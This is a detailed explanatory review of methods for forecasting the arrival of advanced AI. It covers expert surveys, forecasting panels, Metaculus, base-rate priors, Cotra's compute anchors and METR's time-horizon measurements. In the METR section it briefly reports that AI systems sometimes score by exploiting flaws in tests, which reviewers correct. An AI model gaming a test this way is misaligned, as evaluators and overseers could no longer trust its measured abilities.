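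Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, as long as the errors do not all go the same way. That condition is doubtful here, because the wording of the questions pushes whole groups of respondents in one direction. Their better argument is that governments have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and if they ignore researchers' guesses they will rely on someone else's, often without admitting it. The *FAQ* recommends treating the results as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study, and not acting on the exact numbers.

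### How old the answers are

Researchers answered the 2023 survey between 5 and 24 October. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the results as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version followed in October 2025. Citing the journal article by its date can make two-year-old opinions look current. The gap matters because, according to the article, the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031 over the same period.

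Grace says one reason not to wait for journals is that they are slow, and notes that readers had the 2023 results more than a year before the journal printed them. But the full 2024 results were not released early. They were still "coming soon" when she wrote the *FAQ*, and the answers were 21 months old by the time the results appeared.

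## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and polls of specialists

People who forecast every month can give more current opinions than a survey that takes 21 months to appear. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts this way since June 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert in spring 2026 expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In February 2026, the median was much earlier, 2033, both among forecasters on the website Metaculus and among 59 people who lead work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks.

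### Who sits on the expert panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that the institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it drew up lists of much-cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had taken part, of whom 119 worked on policy. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency.

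Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the outcome. Panelists usually give a range as well as a middle figure, so the institute can measure each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. In the first three waves, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. Panelists also give their reasons, and the institute awards prizes for the best ones. One expert explained a wide range by saying it was hard to choose between two stories, one in which people have overhyped AI and the training data will run out, and another in which people still flatter themselves that they are the centre of everything.

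The institute pays experts about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The superforecasters nevertheless spend the longest on each one, a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public.

Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's expert lists had completed a survey, a rate of 7%, which is less than half the rate AI Impacts achieved. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute gives over-represented groups less weight and the others more, which barely changes its results. The reweighting can only correct for traits the institute has measured, and Murphy and colleagues checked its effect on the first three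 waves, well before the 2026 question about AGI.

The main advantage of a panel is that the same people answer again. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership can't explain those increases, as it might in a survey that recruits new people each time. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of these panelists raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

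### The panel's date for AGI

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower bar than Top-Expert-Dominating AI in one respect, because a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than a top expert. It is a higher bar in another, because a company could have such a system for some time before selling it. (A footnote in the institute's own post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on most non-physical tasks.)

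The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that it happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the chance reaches 50% around 2057. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2034 is less than 20%. Multiplying medians from two separate questions is only approximate, but the unconditional date must be later than 2050.

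In the same wave, the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing software tasks of eight hours or more, with 80% success, by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The typical expert therefore expects AI to do a full day's programming fairly soon, but allows about twenty more years for the rest of office work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the later steps to go quickly because AI will be doing the research. The panel may already be too cautious about the first step. Its experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

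In LEAP's first wave, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world was in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures independently. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it. Readers objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded both the paper and its launch post, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The later AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the chance that more than half will agree.

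The next two waves covered AI's risks and then its benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Metaculus and the first general AI system

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus. The site combines them into a consensus and scores each person over time, which gives people a reason to update their forecasts, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. For a question about a date, Metaculus averages people's probability curves, much as AI Impacts does, but gives more weight to recent forecasts. The community median is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%. It can move because people have changed their minds or because a different set of people has updated.

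Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. A single system must meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises:

- It passes a Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from a person.
- It has general robotic abilities. The question's example is assembling an intricate model car from instructions.
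- It scores highly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- It scores highly on APPS, a collection of programming problems.

None of these four conditions requires a system to do a job, so one that met them all might still be unable to replace an office worker. Even a system that had replaced every office worker would fail if it could not assemble the model car. Without this robotics requirement, the date would probably now be earlier. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, requires no robotics, and its median is about three years earlier.

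*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the median forecast in 2020, the first year, as 2062, while Sarma and colleagues give it as about 2070. They may have taken readings on different days. The later readings include one from a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026.

| Date of reading | Community median | Middle half of the probability |
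|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 or about 2070 | Not recorded |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | Not recorded |
| April 2026 | 2032 | Not recorded |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

By February 2025, the median date had moved more than thirty years earlier. Over the next year it moved three years later, and in the eight months after that it moved almost two and a half years earlier. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts changed direction at about the same times. Anyone who compared only the early 2025 and late 2026 medians would think the forecast had hardly changed.

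Metaculus's latest forecast puts the chance of a first general AI system by the end of 2034 at roughly 70%, if the probability is spread evenly between the median and the 75% point. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply less than 20% for LEAP's definition of AGI. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that a platform has to choose checkable conditions, which makes the target narrower and easier to hit, and so makes its dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. But the Metaculus question requires robotics and LEAP's does not, so Metaculus's definition is stricter in that respect.

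Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI. The median is 28 months, with the middle half of the probability between 8 and 117 months. Added to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. This order is odd but not necessarily a mistake. Adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total, only 357 people answered the question about the gap, and a superintelligence might exist before anyone had connected it to a good enough robot.

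The site has a good record on questions that have closed. Sarma and colleagues describe it as well calibrated, which means events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts covered periods from hours to years, so good overall calibration is weak evidence of accuracy on a question that people have been answering since 2020 and that may stay open for another decade.

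### The poll of 59 safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction and similar risks, polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The poll defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had put it to work. Unlike LEAP's definition, this includes physical jobs. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

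The 59 respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2033 and the mean was 2034, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For a 25% chance, 48 people gave a year, and both the median and the mean were 2030.

The mean is later than the median because the late answers are further from the median than the early ones. The earliest answer was 2027, six years before the median, and the latest was 2045, twelve years after it. The mean and median are only about a year apart because nobody gave a very late date, such as those that distort the mean in AI Impacts' survey. Both figures summarise each respondent's median date, so the range from 2027 to 2045 shows how much the respondents disagreed, not how unsure each of them was.

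The absence of late answers is the best reason to doubt that the poll measures expert opinion. A quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought it very unlikely that machines would be able to do everything by 2048, whereas none of the poll's 59 respondents put their 50% date later than 2045. People who think AGI is a century away seldom work on preventing its dangers, and the summit's organisers would have little reason to invite those who do. The respondents also selected themselves by agreeing to publication. One critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and extinction risk, and even less of the thinking in AI research generally.

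The selection does not show that the group is wrong. People who work on a question full time may well know more than researchers who have barely considered it, and the summit's date is close to what Metaculus showed in the same month. But 59 more people selected the same way would probably have given much the same answer, so a larger poll of this kind would not fix the problem.

### Interest rates and investment

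Some economists argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead in ten years. In a standard economic model, the real rate is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is impatience (including any yearly chance of dying), g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% a year adds 18 percentage points to r. Long-term rates well below that level would suggest that lenders do not expect such growth during the life of the loan. But investors may never have considered the matter, or may be wrong about it. Those who are right may also be unable to profit, since nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. If AI enriches a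 few owners while most workers fear for their jobs, those workers may save more, which lowers rates. Government borrowing also affects rates, so even a sharp rise would be hard to interpret.

Sarma and colleagues treat company spending as an implicit forecast. Large technology firms are putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, while the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. But many of the firms that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence for those predictions. A firm might also invest heavily while doubting that AGI is near, because being second would do it too much harm if it were wrong.

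### Rewards for accuracy, and shared numbers

LEAP offers prizes for accuracy and calculates them with proper scoring rules, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose that someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports p. Their expected penalty is

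0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²,

which is smallest when p is 0.3. Exaggerating in either direction costs them, on average. The summit poll had no such reward, and neither did AI Impacts' surveys.

However, the rule can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting 2034 until 2034, and LEAP is a three-year project. A forecast of 2034 could lose points sooner if AGI arrived in 2028, for example. Markets that use real money have a similar problem, according to Sarma and colleagues, because a bettor's capital stays locked up until the question is settled. When few people trade, somebody with a stake in an AI company could also move the price to make AGI look closer or further away.

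Murphy and colleagues hope to avoid waiting for long-term forecasts to resolve by identifying the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions and examining their long-term views. This works only if skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it does, citing an earlier tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of discussion. Todd found that superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting the recent pace of AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly this success fades on less ordinary ones.

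Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters see one another's numbers. Metaculus displays the community's median and quartiles beside the space where users enter their own forecasts. Some of the 59 people at the summit had read other attendees' memos before they answered, although the organisers think that many had not. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. All five groups had seen the same AI systems come out, so their changes may all rest on the same evidence.

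If N people's errors have an average pairwise correlation of c, their mean forecast is about as reliable as the mean of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c) independent forecasts. Nobody has measured c for AGI dates. If it were 0.2, the 59 leaders together would be about as reliable as five independent forecasters, and so would all 1,900 people on Metaculus.

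## Estimates from base rates and computing requirements

Forecasters can also derive dates from theory instead of polls. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and got a median date of about 2050. Within two years she moved her median to 2040. In 2025 another analyst put measured growth rates into a successor of her model and got 2030. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, looked at how long ambitious research usually takes, and in 2021 gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036.

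### Laplace's rule

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Nobody has built AGI, so its observed frequency is zero, but someone still might. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for unbroken runs of the same result. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding.

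By the usual account, AI research began at Dartmouth in 1956. If each year counts as one attempt, researchers will have failed 70 times by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72. The chance that all eight attempts up to the end of 2034 fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 78/79 = 71/79,

because almost everything cancels. That leaves 8/79, or about 10%, for success. In general, the chance of success within the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1).

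The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) discusses several starting years. Laplace's rule gives the following results for four of them.

| Start | Reason for starting then | Failures by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers were starting to represent reasoning in symbols | 376 | 2% |
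| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 9% |
| 1956 | Start of AI research | 70 | 10% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 23% |

The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting each month instead of each year barely changes the 10%. But when Davidson counted each year of one researcher's work as an attempt, his estimate for 2036 rose from 20% to 71%, because the field was growing so fast that much of its total work still lay ahead.

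Estimates based on computing power fall in between. By Davidson's figures, the computation used for the largest AI system grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1956 and 2020. If the largest system of 2036 cost $100 billion to train, computation would grow by about six more. Counting each small percentage increase as an attempt then gives a probability of 6.3/(17.7 + 6.3), or 26%. If that system cost only $100 million, the probability would be 16%.

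### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson's remedy was to choose a more sensible chance for the first attempt. If that chance is 1/N, and failures count at the rate he preferred, the chance of success within the next m attempts becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

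Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gives a probability of 8/377, or about 2%, for the eight years to the end of 2034. He considered any value from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. An N of 100 gives 4.5%, and an N of 1,000 gives 0.7%.

Davidson based this range on comparable kinds of achievement. For example, he listed 11 large scientific and technological advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also estimated that mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 notable conjectures each year. He considered this his least informative comparison, and it now shows a weakness of all base rates, which hold only while the process behind them stays the same. AI now solves open problems too, so the old rate no longer describes mathematics.

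Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted years, 8% when he counted growth in research, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The research estimate was higher than the one based on years because AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. He combined the three estimates, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. He sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting probability seemed unreasonable, so the final 8% partly reflects what he already found believable.

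The most serious objection is that the method leaves out everything known about current AI. The only evidence it adds each year is that AGI has not arrived. With N at 300, the years from 2021 to 2026 lower the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370, regardless of how much AI improved in that time. Davidson listed this weakness himself. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high because AI was then so far from AGI, but now it probably makes them too low.

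Davidson defends his estimate as a starting point. It is what someone should believe if they had lived in isolation since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. That person should then revise the estimate in light of other evidence. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the work, rejected even this starting point, because AI research never had a clear "first trial" that could be given a probability. Davidson had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances of AGI in these models came within a factor of two of his estimate. That answers the complaint about separate trials fairly well, but not the one about the starting probability, which affects the result more than anything else.

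The calculation also shows that the long wait for AGI is weak evidence that it is still far off. For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/300, seventy years without success lower it only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

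Cotra started from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it would take to train an AI of similar ability. The milestone she forecast was transformative AI. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew the computing requirement, so she spread her probability over six guesses, called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists each anchor's middle value, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it.

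| Anchor | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
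| More than any of these | | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience an AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word takes about a second of experience. Cotra's short horizon goes up to about 17 minutes, her medium one to 12 days and her long one to 32 years. She considered the choice of horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

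Next she estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was then the chance that a developer could afford enough computation by that year. It reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

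In August 2022 Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Interpolating between her published points gives a rise from about 13% to about 28% for the end of 2034. The first reason she gave was a change to the milestone. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought it enough to automate most of AI research, because that would soon produce the remaining abilities. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

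### When supply meets need

If supply grows at a steady rate, the crossing date takes one line to calculate:

years to wait = log₁₀(need ÷ supply) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor).

Suppose that the largest training run in 2020 used 10²⁴ FLOP and that transformative AI requires 10³⁴, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold a year, it reaches the requirement in 2030. If it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, it reaches it in 2040. A requirement a thousand times larger would add three years at the faster rate and six at the slower one, so even an error that large can shift the date less than an error in the growth rate.

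Something like this happened to Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured figure was 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed.

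Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image-recognition software, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Even the study's rate, an improvement of about 68% a year, would have been much too low. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least.

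In 2023 Davidson extended the model to include AI's contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into that version and got 2030. This is good evidence that the growth rates caused most of the error, but it does not confirm 2030, because nobody has yet been able to check the estimates of how much computing is needed.

### The Direct Approach

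Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's estimates of the computing needed covered more than 20 orders of magnitude and that nobody could test them before human-level AI arrived. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, uses measurements of language models instead of brains. They imagine an expert trying to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. If the expert would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell, they assume that the AI can do the work that goes into writing such papers.

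A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and its average error is its loss, L. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. E is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which no amount of training removes. The remainder, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. To be 99% sure, the judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 99. If each token supplies 0.05, that takes 92 tokens. A human judge who learns 50 times more slowly needs 4,600, a little less than the 5,600 in a typical scientific paper.

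With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues measured, an AI needs about three million times as much computation to stay undetected for ten times as long, so small differences in assumptions about the judge greatly change the estimate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) uses a staff poll for how much slower human judges are, with most of the probability between 10 and 290 times. The computation needed differs by more than nine orders of magnitude between the two ends of that range. The new method is hardly more precise than Cotra's, but it is easier to test because researchers could measure how well people detect AI text.

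It also gives only an upper limit on the computing needed. An AI that nobody can tell from an expert must be competent, but competence may not require such a close match. A Go program, for example, could play brilliantly in a way that is clearly not human. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch AI lowered its estimates of the computing needed, and combined them with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. That implies a little over 60% by the end of 2034. Epoch AI warned that this was what the trends implied if they continued, not its overall view.

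### Disputes about the anchors

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that averaging guesses does not help when they have no connection to how AI works. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which should cast doubt on the method's other numbers. The essay responds to Astral Codex Ten, which had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. That argument defends the median fairly well, but not the early and late ends of the forecast, which depend on the extreme anchors. The early end turned out to matter most, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

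Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had predicted that AI would come sooner than 2050 and that some new approach would make the whole calculation irrelevant. The prediction about timing looks right, but the one about a new approach is harder to judge. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* counts the discovery that AI does better when it uses more computation to answer each question as such an approach. Cotra's model of training costs left this out. A commenter objected that the extra computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend much less than larger training runs do.

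Critics also say that data, not computing power, may hold AI back. A reader of Cotra's draft answered that anyone who believes this can adjust her framework by raising the estimated requirements and replacing the trend in algorithms with one in data collection. The reader conceded that the forecasts would then be more "boring". But because the framework can fit any opinion about the bottleneck, it gives no reason to prefer one.

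### What remains useful

Researchers can now measure how AI's abilities grow from month to month, so they no longer need comparisons with worms or brains to estimate how far AI is from human intelligence. The AI Futures Project still compares the supply of effective compute with the amount needed, but its original model based the amount needed for an Automated Coder on measured time horizons. Base rates remain useful mainly to people who doubt that any current trend leads to AGI, since they need another starting point.

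The computing models also show when growth is likely to slow, which a trend line alone cannot. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and its central estimate of the limit for a single run was about 0.14% of world output, or roughly $165 billion in that year. If spending doubled every year, it would reach that limit around 2034. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, and further progress would have to come mostly from better chips and algorithms. This is one reason a forecaster can think AI has a high chance of surpassing human intelligence in the next ten years and still leave substantial probability for the second half of the century.

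## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters can also start from measurements of AI itself and assume that recent trends will continue. They choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, measure its present value, estimate how fast it grows, decide what value would count as reaching the milestone, and calculate when the quantity will reach that value. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, as it was for computing power.

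The best-known quantity that forecasters extrapolate is METR's time horizon. Extrapolating from its spring 2026 figures gives a date of mid-2029 for AI that can do a year-long programming project if the recent growth rate continues, or late 2031 if the long-run rate does. Anyone can check the measurements and the arithmetic, but the time horizon that would count as surpassing human intelligence is largely a guess.

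### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so that a computer can score the result. Tasks in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To find most of these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (two hours, for attempts of one hour and four hours). Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. The contractors know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to a new employee.

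An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the system got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and correct them. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P(t) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5, h was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two points fix β at about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only when tasks are as short as about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks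 could spoil the result.

A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less time. The AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Measurements up to November 2026

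In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon for both versions of the suite.

| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

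The first row barely changed partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks about 20% faster, mainly because of the new tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The choice of period matters even more. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of less than fourfold a year, and 89 days means about seventeenfold. Estimates from short periods are also unstable. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

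| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |
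| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week | Not recorded |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explains that the range is wide because few of the tasks are hard enough for the newest models. People had also timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so the other 26 lengths were estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and corrected the figure in March.

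METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the result for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Soon after the January release, the post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth this fast would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and receive rewards for good answers, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November.

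Cotra had made her own forecast in January, relying mostly on the long-run rate. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was near 40 hours by the autumn, so her median was too low by a little less than one doubling.

### From a horizon to a date

An AI that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a programmer, so the AI Futures Project bases its requirement on the 80% horizon. The longest that METR had measured by spring 2026 was about three hours. If AI can take over all of a company's programming once this horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, the horizon must grow 667-fold, or double 9.4 times. If each doubling takes four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, that will take 37.5 months from the middle of April 2026, until around the beginning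 of June 2029. If each takes seven months, METR's long-run figure, it will take 66 months, until October 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other requirements.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one working week) | 3.7 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 9.4 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
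| 6,000 hours (three years) | 11.0 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 16.0 | August 2031 | August 2035 |

As with computing requirements, the growth rate can affect the forecast date more than the requirement does. A 2,000-hour horizon would arrive as late as the end of 2034 only if the doubling time averaged about 11 months, which is longer than any METR has published.

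Mistakes in the human timings matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested bias is that METR's strongest contractors may have done the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower.

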